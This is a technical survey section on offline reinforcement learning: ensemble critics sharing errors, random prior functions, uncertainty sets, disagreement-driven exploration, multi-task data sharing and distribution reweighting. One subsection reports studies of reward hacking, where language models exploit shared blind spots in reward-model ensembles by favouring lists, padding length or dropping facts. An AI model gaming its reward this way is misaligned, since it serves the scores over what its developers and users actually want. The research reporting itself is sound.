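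Kim and colleagues propose a different method, unsupervised-to-online reinforcement learning (U2O). They ignore the task's reward during offline training and use HILP to train the agent on many artificial rewards, each for moving in a particular direction in a learned feature space. Once the real reward is known, the agent finds the closest artificial one and fine-tunes the corresponding policy and critic. Unlike ESR-O2O, U2O does not freeze its representation.

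U2O also adjusts for differences in the size of rewards. With γ = 0.98, a steady reward of 0.2 gives a value of 10, while a steady reward of 1 gives 50, so an inherited critic's targets would jump after a switch between the two. Kim and colleagues prevent this by giving the old and new rewards the same mean and spread, which improved performance considerably on tasks with frequent rewards. ESR-O2O also inherits its critics, but its published algorithm does not include this step.

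In four ExORL environments, including the walker and quadruped, Kim and colleagues used one pre-trained model for each robot and fine-tuned it for four tasks, with eight seeds. The fine-tuned agents performed as well as or better than agents that had used the correct task reward throughout, and agents that started with new networks and the offline data. The comparison with new networks is missing for ESR-O2O. Fine-tuning also worked better than using the zero-shot policy unchanged.

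In additional tests, transferring the critic helped more than transferring the policy, although both helped. On the large AntMaze dataset with diverse data, the full method scored 94.5, while an agent whose critic started from only HILP's distance features scored 5.5. Kim and colleagues think the critic benefits from training to predict values before fine-tuning, even with a different reward. ESR-O2O also learns its representations through bootstrapping, but it trains them to predict the future under one changing policy instead of training on many artificial tasks.

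The broad ExORL data may account for much of U2O's success. To test U2O on narrow data, Kim and colleagues recorded a million transitions from a single trained policy in two AntMaze environments. On this data, U2O's advantage over ordinary offline-to-online training almost disappeared, even though the goal stayed the same.

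## When ensemble members share the same error

An ensemble gives cautious value estimates where data are scarce only if its members disagree there. Nguyen and colleagues explain this by treating the members as a range of plausible value functions. But an ensemble adds no observations, so its predictions for an action missing from the log depend on how each network generalises. Networks with the same architecture and data may generalise in the same way.

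### Agreement on a wrong value

Suppose a robot's log contains pushes with forces of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which are worth 4, 5 and 6. Ten critics fit these values closely and continue the trend, so their estimates for a push of 1.0 have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1. But a push that strong tips the robot over and is worth only 2. By the earlier formula, the minimum of the ten estimates is still about 9.8, and with 500 critics it would be 9.7. The agent therefore prefers the bad push to the recorded one worth 6.

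One can split the estimate of critic k into the true value, an error b that all critics share and an error $e_k$ of its own:

$$Q_k=Q_{\text{true}}+b+e_k$$

The spread between critics depends only on their individual errors. If these errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the average of N critics is b² + σ²/N, which is 64 + 0.001 in the example. Adding critics reduces only the second term.

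Successor representations can share errors too. At the fork, one network predicted two visits to A after the unrecorded turn to B, and the other predicted five. If both had generalised from the recorded turn, each predicting nine visits to A, their predictions would have matched and wrongly implied that the two turns lead to the same place. After the reward moved to B, applying the reward weights to these predictions would give both turns a value of 0.

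### Overconfident critics on narrow hopper data

Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, encountered overconfident critics while testing a way to use disagreement after training. They train two policies separately on the same data. One imitates the recorded actions, and the other comes from TD3-N, a method that trains ten critics and uses their minimum in the targets. When the agent acts, it takes the TD3-N action $a_{RL}$ instead of the imitated action $a_{BC}$ only if

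$$Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{RL})-f(\sigma_D)\,\sigma_Q(s,a_{RL})\ge Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{BC})$$

$Q_{\text{med}}$ is the median of the critics' estimates and $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation. The multiplier f grows as $\sigma_D$, the scaled spread of returns in the dataset, gets smaller, so the agent is more cautious when all the recorded episodes had similar returns.

The table shows average scores over five seeds on D4RL datasets. All tests used the task the data came from.

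| Dataset | Imitation | TD3-N, ten critics | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.6 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| Hopper, medium | 51.5 | 100.7 | 101.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 51.3 | 61.5 | 88.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Walker, expert | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |

On the hopper's expert data, TD3-N almost completely failed, although imitation alone scored 110.6. Switching scored only about a third as much, and its results varied widely between seeds. Neggatu and colleagues observed during training that the narrow data made the critics overconfident, so their disagreement was an unreliable signal outside the data. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, since the paper does not report how much the critics disagreed on actions missing from the data.

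A larger multiplier cannot easily fix this kind of failure. In the robot's push example, the critics' standard deviation is 0.1, so the multiplier would have to exceed 40 before the agent preferred the recorded action worth 6. But letting the multiplier vary by dataset helped where the critics disagreed more. On the walker's expert data, it raised the score from 80.9 with a fixed multiplier to about 105.

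### What differs where ensembles help

The same ten critics worked well on the hopper's medium-replay data, which contain early failures and many different actions. A critic trained on falls has some evidence of how much a bad action lowers the return. In the example, a single recorded fall at a force of 0.9 would break the upward trend. Expert data contain few such failures. Ghasemipour and colleagues gave a similar reason for adding a CQL-style penalty on narrow data.

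Variety in the data explains only part of the result. The hopper's medium data also come from a single policy, yet TD3-N scored 100.7 on them. A partly trained hopper probably falls more often than an expert, and those falls may provide the missing evidence. The robot also matters. On the walker's expert data, switching nearly matched imitation, so the critics' estimates were good enough for choosing when to imitate.

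The ant mazes are another favourable case. In the medium and large mazes, imitation scored 0 and TD3-N at most 8.3, but switching between them scored 41 to 71. The switching rule uses the critics' median values as well as their disagreement, so disagreement may not explain all of the improvement.

Neggatu and colleagues suggest that methods such as EDAC, which makes the critics' slopes differ, could reduce the overconfidence, but that they would need more computation and perform worse on other datasets.

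### Bootstrap samples

The statistical bootstrap is a common way to make ensemble members differ. Each member trains on its own random sample of the log, drawn with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. In a large log, each transition is missing from about 37% of these samples. If the log from the fork contains a single turn to B, roughly a third of the members never train on it, and their estimates for that turn may differ from the others'.

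Bootstrapping makes members disagree about rare transitions, but it cannot produce evidence about missing ones. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. If every observed reward is zero, as in the corridor expert's relabelled log, all members may learn to predict zero everywhere.

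### Random prior functions

Osband and colleagues give each member a second network with random weights that never change. This network is the member's prior function $p_k$, and the member's prediction is the sum of the two:

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_{\theta_k}(s,a)+p_k(s,a)$$

Training adjusts only $f_{\theta_k}$, so that the sum of its output and the fixed prior fits the data. Suppose a recorded action has a value of 0, and two members' priors for it are 3 and −2. Their trained networks learn to output −3 and 2, which makes both predictions 0. For an unrecorded action, the priors might be 1 and 2. If the trained networks give the same outputs as before, the predictions are −2 and 4, so the members disagree on this action even though they agree on the recorded one.

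For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible weights given the data and the prior. Take a feature that is either present with value 1 or absent. If n records contain it and no other feature, the variance of its weight is

$$\frac{1}{n/\sigma^2+1/\lambda}$$

where σ² is the noise variance and λ the prior variance. With both equal to 1, the variance is 1 without any records, 0.1 with 9 and 0.01 with 99. Uncertainty therefore remains at its prior level until relevant data arrive. Deep networks have no such guarantee.

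The experiments test online exploration, where disagreement among ensemble members leads the agent to try different actions. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a member at random and takes the actions with the highest values under that member's estimates until the episode ends. If that member overestimates an unfamiliar state, the agent goes there and learns that the estimate was too high.

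In one test, the agent moves down an N × N grid, one row per step, and earns a reward only if it moves right every time. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, and the action that moves right varies from cell to cell. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes to learn this. Osband and colleagues tested ensembles of 20 members on grids of up to 60 rows. Only the ensemble with prior functions solved large grids, and its learning time grew roughly as N³. Pulling each network's weights towards their random starting values was much less effective. On a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright, the ensemble with priors was the only method to earn any positive reward.

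An offline agent has to use the disagreement for caution instead, so the size of the prior matters a great deal. If priors raised the standard deviation for the push of 1.0 from 0.1 to 5, the minimum of ten critics would be about 2.3, and the agent would avoid the push. With a standard deviation of 1, the minimum would be about 8.5, and the agent would still choose it. But the larger prior would also make the agent avoid an unrecorded action that really is worth 10. Nothing in the log distinguishes these cases, so the engineer has to choose the prior based on assumptions.

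### Uncertainty sets

Even when critics disagree, taking a separate minimum for each action discards some information. In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) replace the minimum with an uncertainty set, a collection of plausible values for all the actions in a state. The agent evaluates its policy under the worst member of the set. Their method, ERSAC, applies to problems with a limited number of separate actions.

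Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 2, and a second critic values them at 2 and 10. Both critics value a policy that chooses each action half the time at 6. SAC-N takes the minimum for each action, so it values the policy at 2, as if both actions could be worth only 2 at the same time. Chenreddy and Delage show that this corresponds to a box-shaped uncertainty set. Their convex hull contains only mixtures of the critics' predictions, so it gives the policy a value of 6. For a policy that always takes the first action, both sets give 2.

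Their third shape is an ellipsoid, which depends on the critics' mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a policy with action probabilities π, the worst value in the set is

$$\mu^{\top}\pi-\Upsilon\sqrt{\pi^{\top}\Sigma\pi}$$

The radius Υ determines how cautious the agent is. In the example, the two actions' errors cancel, so the even mixture again has a value of 6. An ellipsoid can also leave out extreme critics, and the version that covers 90% of the predictions usually did better than one that covers all of them.

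Another version avoids training a full ensemble by using an Epinet, a single network that takes a random vector as an extra input and gives a different prediction for each vector. Part of the Epinet is a fixed random prior like the one Osband and colleagues use. The table shows scores scaled so that a reference policy gets 100, and averaged over data from risk-seeking, neutral and risk-averse collectors.

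| Task and data | SAC-N (box) | Convex hull | 90% ellipsoid | Epinet ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 10 transitions per state | 47 | 58 | 60 | not tested |
| RiverSwim, 1,000 transitions per state | 99 | 99 | 100 | not tested |
| CartPole, 1,000 transitions | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 |
| CartPole, 100,000 transitions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 transitions | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
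| LunarLander, 100,000 transitions | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 |

The shape of the set mattered most when data were scarce. With more data, the differences almost disappeared on RiverSwim and CartPole but only shrank on LunarLander. With 1,000 LunarLander transitions, the ordinary ensemble and the Epinet scored the same, so the fixed prior did not visibly improve the score there. The Epinet's advantage was that it needed less computation.

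An uncertainty set cannot create disagreement that the critics lack. If all of them value the bad push at about 10, every set built from their predictions lies close to 10. Training also tends to remove disagreement. When all members have the same target y, the average squared error over members is

$$(\bar q-y)^2+\operatorname{Var}(q)$$

where $\bar q$ is their average prediction. The loss is lowest when the variance is zero. Chenreddy and Delage warn that the members can collapse to a single estimate unless something prevents it, such as early stopping or a prior.

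These experiments also did not cover the hardest case. The collectors chose a random action 10% of the time, so every action had some chance of appearing in each state they visited. The reward was the same in testing as in training.

### Learning from other members' data

More diversity can also do harm once the agent acts again. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) studies ensembles in which each member has its own policy. The members take turns acting for an episode and store their experience in a shared memory, so with ten members, each collects only about 10% of the data it learns from.

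Lin and colleagues tested bootstrapped DQN, the method to which Osband and colleagues added prior functions, on 55 Atari games, and an ensemble of soft actor-critic agents on four simulated robots. In most of the games and on three of the four robots, individual members did worse than a single agent trained with the same total data. Combining the members' choices, by voting in the games and averaging on the robots, often made up for the loss. In many games where the combined ensemble beat a single agent, its individual members did not, so the benefit came mostly from voting rather than better exploration.

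To isolate the cause, the researchers trained two agents on identical batches from a shared memory. One agent collected 90% of the data and the other 10%. The agent that collected 10% did much worse, trailing the other by about as much as an ensemble member trails a single agent. Coverage was the same for both, so the difference must come from learning mostly from another policy's behaviour, which gives an agent few chances to correct its own estimates by acting on them.

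This result does not mean that broad coverage is harmful. Members of the ten-policy ensemble did better than the agent that collected 10% of the data in the two-agent test, even though their data came from more policies. Lin and colleagues think this suggests that the wider coverage was probably very useful.

A larger memory helped on two robots but left the problem largely unchanged in most of the Atari games tested. Using fewer members or sharing more layers improved the individual policies but reduced the benefit of voting. The researchers had more success training each member to also predict the others' values, which improves its representation while keeping the policies separate.

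SAC-N and ESR-O2O have several critics but only one policy, so all their online experience comes from the policy they are improving. They avoid this particular problem during fine-tuning, but during offline training none of the data come from the learner, no matter how many networks it has.

### Reward models with the same blind spots

Language model training provides an example of shared errors. Developers often train a reward model on human choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to exploit mistakes in the scores, which is called reward hacking.

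In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ensembles prevent this. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differ from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differ only in fine-tuning.

In one test, the reward models selected the best of several summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model then compared the selected summaries with those of the original language model. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining and 90% with five pretrained separately. The separately pretrained models had also been trained on different samples of text, so that ensemble had some extra data as well as different starting weights.

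Neither kind of ensemble eliminated reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the goal was quality, and lost numerical details when the goal was factual accuracy. The ensemble members gave higher scores to responses with these changes, so averaging could not remove them. The researchers suggest that training produces responses far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

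*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for averaged reward models. As the number n of independently trained reward models grows, the resulting language model approaches the one that their expected reward would produce. The bound on the remaining difference in true reward shrinks as 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. The ensemble therefore approaches the ideal result if the expected reward is correct, but adding more models does not remove a bias they all share. The paper has no experiments with ensembles.

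### Does conservative training make reward hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that cautious offline training can increase reward hacking later. They trained a language model with 14 billion parameters on human preferences, using three strengths of a penalty β meant to keep it close to its original behaviour. They then continued training it online, using the average score of three smaller reward models, each trained on a bootstrap sample. They measured true performance by accuracy on school mathematics problems.

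Hacking is measured by dividing the reward score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtracting the scaled accuracy from the scaled reward score. The positive differences are added up over training.

| Penalty β | Hacking damage | Disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Damage rises with β, but three runs are weak evidence of a trend. Three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the paper's reported significance level below 0.05 is not credible. The experiment also covers only one family of models. The online penalty depends on β too, so the three runs differ in more than their offline training.

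The damage measure has problems too. The gap was negative for most of training, which means accuracy rose more than the reward score relative to their starting values. With the weakest penalty, the gap fell as low as −3 million. A starting accuracy of zero could produce such a number, because the formula would then divide by a tiny constant. In that case, the damage scores would not be comparable between runs.

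Sahoo and colleagues propose that a strong penalty makes responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data, but their measurements give this little support. Response variety, measured as entropy, was almost identical in all three cases, and a stronger penalty brought responses slightly closer to the training data.

The reward models disagreed more as β increased, unlike the overconfident critics on the hopper data. But the online training used only their average score. The experiment had no run that penalised disagreement and none with a single reward model, so it cannot show whether the ensemble reduced the damage.

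## Collecting or reweighting data to make up for narrow coverage

If the log from the fork contains no turn to B, training more networks on it cannot show where that turn leads. An engineer who can still run the agent may be able to collect the missing transitions. Otherwise, logs from other tasks may contain them. If neither works, the only option is to use the existing log more carefully, for example by giving more weight to the records that matter for the new task.

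### Exploring where the networks disagree

The agents that collected ExORL's data explored without regard to what a forward-backward model had already learned. In *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) use the model to choose where to collect data. They train five forward networks but only one backward network. Sharing the backward network matters because rotating the outputs of both networks together changes those outputs but not the dot products used to predict future visits. Five separate pairs could therefore have very different outputs and still make the same predictions.

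For a task vector z, each forward network gives its own Q-value, $F_k(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. The uncertainty is the variance of these values:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left[Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)\right]=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\left(F_k(s,a,z)-\bar F(s,a,z)\right)^{\top}z\right)^2$$

Here K is the number of forward networks and $\bar F$ is their average output. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Draw random task vectors and compute the variance for the action that each one's policy would take in the current state.
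2. Follow the policy with the highest variance, and choose again every 100 steps.
3. Add the new transitions to the memory and train all the networks on it.

Suppose the five networks were trained only on turns to A. For a reward at A, they all estimate the value of that turn at 9, so the variance is 0. For a reward at B, they estimate the value of the unrecorded turn to B at −2, 1, 4, 7 and 10, with a mean of 4 and a variance of 18. The policy for B uses the mean, so it turns to B, because 4 is more than the 0 for turning to A. The agent follows this policy because the variance is high. Once it has recorded where the turn leads, training can bring all five values to 9. A pessimistic agent with the same networks would use the lowest estimate, −2, and keep going to A.

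An exploring agent has less need for pessimism than one that cannot check its estimates, because it can check them without losing task reward. But the rule depends only on the action each policy would choose. If the five values for turning to B averaged less than 0, the policy for B would turn to A, where the networks agree, and the agent would have no reason to try B. Shared errors are also a problem here, because the agent has no incentive to visit places where all five networks are wrong in the same way.

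Armengol Urpí and colleagues tested the method on 15 tasks in five simulated environments, with ten random seeds. The agents started with no data, and the team measured their zero-shot performance every 100,000 steps. The baselines were an agent that followed random task vectors, one that took random actions, and a forward-backward model trained offline on existing RND data. Exploring by disagreement needed fewer steps than random task vectors in all five environments and ended with similar or better scores. The paper shows this in learning curves and gives no single figure for the steps saved. The gap was smallest on the cheetah, where random task vectors already explored well.

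This method adds information because it records transitions that no earlier dataset contained. The experiments simplified the task by giving the backward network only the parts of the state relevant to the rewards, such as position in the maze. They also don't show how well the method would repair a model that was already trained on a narrow log.

### Exploring rare states

An agent that acts in the environment can still collect narrow data. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a forward-backward model on a simulated four-legged robot that followed random task vectors. The variety of the robot's behaviour stopped growing, and its performance declined. The robot also dragged its feet, which a penalty for unnatural movement fixed. However, the penalty reduced variety further, possibly because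 the robot could easily avoid it by standing still.

Their remedy chooses which states to revisit by how rare they are, rather than by ensemble disagreement. One network estimates the density of the stored data around each state. The agent then picks a stored state s with a weight inversely proportional to the square of the density, so a state in a region with a tenth of the density gets 100 times the weight. The agent uses B(s) as its task vector to reach that state again. This works even if an ensemble would be overconfident, but it can waste time on states that are rare and irrelevant. To limit this, they measured density only over the robot's horizontal velocity or the tilt of its body.

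This method had the highest average score on 17 velocity tasks, with five seeds, and did especially well at high speeds. It was about as good as picking stored states uniformly on the tilt tasks, though it learned more slowly and did worse at small angles. The policies worked on a real robot without further training. Hu and colleagues did not compare their method with ensemble disagreement, and they warn that its policies will still struggle with behaviour far outside the collected data.

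Recorded motion can provide additional data where it exists. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a model for a humanoid robot on its own experience in a simulator and a dataset of recorded motion. But according to Hu and colleagues, large motion datasets are not readily available for four-legged robots.

### Exploring to find an unknown reward

A pre-trained model usually gets its task vector from states with known rewards. But if the reward is a user's feedback, for example, the agent may have to act before it observes any reward. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) uses the pre-trained model to search for the reward.

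They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $\phi^{\top}z_r$, plus noise. After each step, the agent updates its estimate $\hat Z_t$ of the weights by regression. It also records the features it has observed in a matrix $V_t$, which starts as λ times the identity matrix and grows by $\phi\phi^{\top}$ with every state visited. It then chooses the next task vector:

$$Z_t=\arg\max_z\left[\psi(S_t,z)^{\top}\hat Z_t+\sqrt{\beta_t}\sqrt{\psi(S_t,z)^{\top}V_t^{-1}\psi(S_t,z)}\right]$$

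The dot product is the return the agent currently expects from the policy for z. The square-root term is a bonus for visiting features the agent has rarely observed, and $\beta_t$ sets its strength. Suppose each feature marks one region of a maze, λ and $\beta_t$ are 1, and the agent has spent 99 steps in one region and none in another. A policy that is expected to make five discounted visits to the familiar region gets a bonus of 5/√100 = 0.5, while a policy expected to make five to the new region gets 5/√1 = 5.

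Bagot and colleagues tested this in a 9 × 9 grid with nine features. The agent could follow the best policy after observing about 100 to 150 noisy rewards, whereas labelling every state in advance would take 81 labels. The agent explored only as finely as its features allowed. When the features marked regions of the grid, it visited each region but had no incentive to enter the far corners.

The experiment did not test a model pre-trained on narrow data, and such a model could fail badly. The agent's observations improve its estimate of the reward, but the pre-trained model stays fixed, so the agent learns nothing new about where actions lead. Suppose a model trained on the corridor expert's log wrongly predicts five visits to cell 1 under some task vector whose policy actually walks right. The bonus makes the agent choose that vector. The agent never reaches cell 1, so the bonus does not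 shrink, and the agent may keep choosing the same vector until $\beta_t$ falls. If the model instead predicts no visits to cell 1 under any policy, no bonus attracts the agent there.

Training ψ on the new transitions could break this loop, because each failed attempt would lower the predicted visits. Bagot and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot proceed if the model has not learned a good policy or if the features cannot express the reward. They suggest ensembles as one way to handle unreliable predictions.

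### Borrowing data from other tasks

An engineer without access to the environment may have logs of the same robot doing other tasks. If the reward function for the target task is known, the engineer can relabel those logs with the target task's rewards and add them to its data. *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that adding this data can make performance worse. The table gives average scores on four tasks per robot. PBRL is a single-task method that penalises disagreement within an ensemble.

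| Training | Walker | Quadruped | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, own data only | 363.6 | 437.1 | 106.7 |
| CQL, with shared data | 419.4 | 436.0 | 54.6 |
| PBRL, own data only | 522.2 | 561.8 | 125.4 |

Sharing data between tasks helped CQL on the walker, where the tasks have much in common, but halved its score on the robot arm, where each task is to reach for a different corner. Bai and colleagues explain that CQL implicitly keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour, which after sharing includes movements in conflicting directions.

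Their own method, uncertainty-based data sharing (UTDS), extends PBRL to shared data. It trains five critics and uses the standard deviation of their values, Γ, as a penalty. Each critic has its own target, from which UTDS subtracts only 0.001Γ. Most of the caution comes from two other places: the policy maximises the lowest of the five values, and a further loss pulls the value of actions sampled from the current policy towards

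$$Q(s,a)-\beta_2\,\Gamma(s,a)$$

The multiplier $\beta_2$ starts at 3 and shrinks during training as the critics become more accurate. UTDS keeps all the shared data, while an earlier method, conservative data sharing, keeps only the 10% of transitions with the highest cautious value estimates. Skipping this selection cut the time for a million training steps from about 16 hours to under 7.

For a problem small enough for a table, the theoretical version of the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, where N is the number of records of the state-action pair. With λ = 1, a pair without records has a penalty of 1, and 99 shared records reduce it to 0.1. If the shared records concern other pairs, the penalty stays at 1. In linear problems, with Γ suitably scaled, the shortfall from the best policy π* satisfies

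$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Sharing data therefore improves the guarantee if the data are relevant and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This result does not fully hold for deep networks, which learn their features during training. In the experiments, the critics' disagreement about the main task's own data sometimes rose slightly after sharing.

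Each of the 12 tasks had five types of dataset, and the researchers ran three seeds. On the robot arm, shared data improved UTDS in most cases. On the other robots, sharing helped mainly when the task's own data were random, medium or medium-replay. When the task's own data came from an expert, there was little room for improvement, and scores on the quadruped fell slightly. The exception was the walker's flipping task, which running data improved even then. The walker's running task gained little from the other tasks' data, perhaps because none of those data contained the best behaviour for running.

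Sharing adds only information that the other tasks' logs contain. In the corridor, a log of one expert walking right and a log of another walking left together cover both goals, although each log is narrow. If both experts had walked right, sharing their logs would not help. Bai and colleagues did not test combinations of narrow logs, because they shared only replay datasets, which they chose for their coverage.

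### Reweighting the data for a new task

In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) look for a better task vector for a trained forward-backward model, without collecting or borrowing data. Regions where the data are dense dominate the usual task vector, which is the average of r(s)B(s). In a two-dimensional example with data concentrated near the inner edge of a ring, the usual vector blurred rewards shaped like a square or a cross, while the new method recovered the shapes.

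It does this by estimating how often a policy would visit each recorded pair, compared with how often the pair appears in the data:

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\beta}(s,a)}$$

Here $d^{\beta}$ is the data distribution, so w is the ratio behind the concentrability coefficient, which was 200 for the rare pair in the earlier example. Estimating such ratios normally requires a separate optimisation for each task, but a forward-backward model already contains them. The policy's share of visits is its successor measure, averaged over starting states and actions and scaled by 1 − γ:

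$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\left[M^{\pi}(s_0,a_0,s,a)\right]$$

The model approximates $M^{\pi_z}$ as $F(s_0,a_0,z)^{\top}B(s,a)$ times the data distribution. Dividing by $d^{\beta}$ cancels that distribution, and B does not depend on the start, so it comes out of the average:

$$w_z(s,a)\approx(1-\gamma)\,W_z^{\top}B(s,a),\qquad W_z=\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\left[F(s_0,a_0,z)\right]$$

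With γ = 0.9, a dot product of 2,000 gives the ratio of 200.

Averaging the recorded rewards, each weighted by $w = d^{\pi}/d^{\beta}$, gives the policy's average reward per step, because $d^{\beta}$ times $w$ is $d^{\pi}$. Suppose 90% of the data are at A and 10% at B, with a reward of 1 at B. For a policy that spends all its time at B, $w$ is 0 at A and 10 at B, so the estimate is 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1, the correct value.

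The method, called ZOL, starts from the usual task vector $z_0$ and changes it by gradient ascent, typically for 100 to 200 steps, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\beta}}\left[w_z(s,a)\,(r-\bar r)\right]-\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{d^{\beta}}\left[(w_z(s,a)-1)^2\right]-\lambda_2\lVert z-z_0\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the data. The $\lambda_1$ term keeps the policy's visits close to the data distribution, and the $\lambda_2$ term keeps the search close to $z_0$. ZOL keeps the networks fixed during the search. For stability, it makes the weights positive, scales them to an average of 1 and caps very large ones.

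On 16 ExORL tasks, ZOL averaged 627.2, compared with 592.5 for the usual task vector and 616.9 for LoLA, which needs online interaction. However, the published settings differ from task to task. When the same settings were used for all 16 tasks, the reported averages ranged from 593 to 597 depending on the settings, so much of the gain may come from tuning. The RND data also had broad coverage.

Results elsewhere were mixed. On eight groups of OGBench tasks, the average success rate was 0.47 for ZOL and 0.45 for the usual vector. ZOL's lead came entirely from one puzzle, where it scored 0.14 and the usual vector scored 0. On a simulated humanoid, ZOL did better on 31 tasks and worse on 14. Its score rose from 43 to 241 on one arm-raising task but fell from 258 to 160 on another.

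For state-action pairs missing from the dataset, $d^{\beta}$ is 0 and the ratio is undefined. Asadulaev and colleagues set $w$ to 0 for these pairs, so they cannot add reward that the data does not support to the estimate, whereas with an ordinary critic they can.

The protection is incomplete in practice. $W_z$ depends on F's output for the actions that the policy picks at the start, and those actions may be missing from the data. Scaling the weights can also hide missing data. Suppose a policy would spend 20% of its time on recorded pairs with a reward of 1 and the rest on unrecorded pairs with a reward of 0. Setting w to 0 outside the data gives the correct average reward, 0.2. But the weights on the recorded pairs then average only 0.2, and scaling them to average 1 raises the estimate to 1.

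Even exact weights can only change how much each recorded transition counts. Asadulaev and colleagues say that when a task needs sustained behaviour outside the data, the correction can only trade performance against caution. On the corridor expert's relabelled log, the estimated return is zero for every task vector, so the search has no basis for choosing one that leads left.
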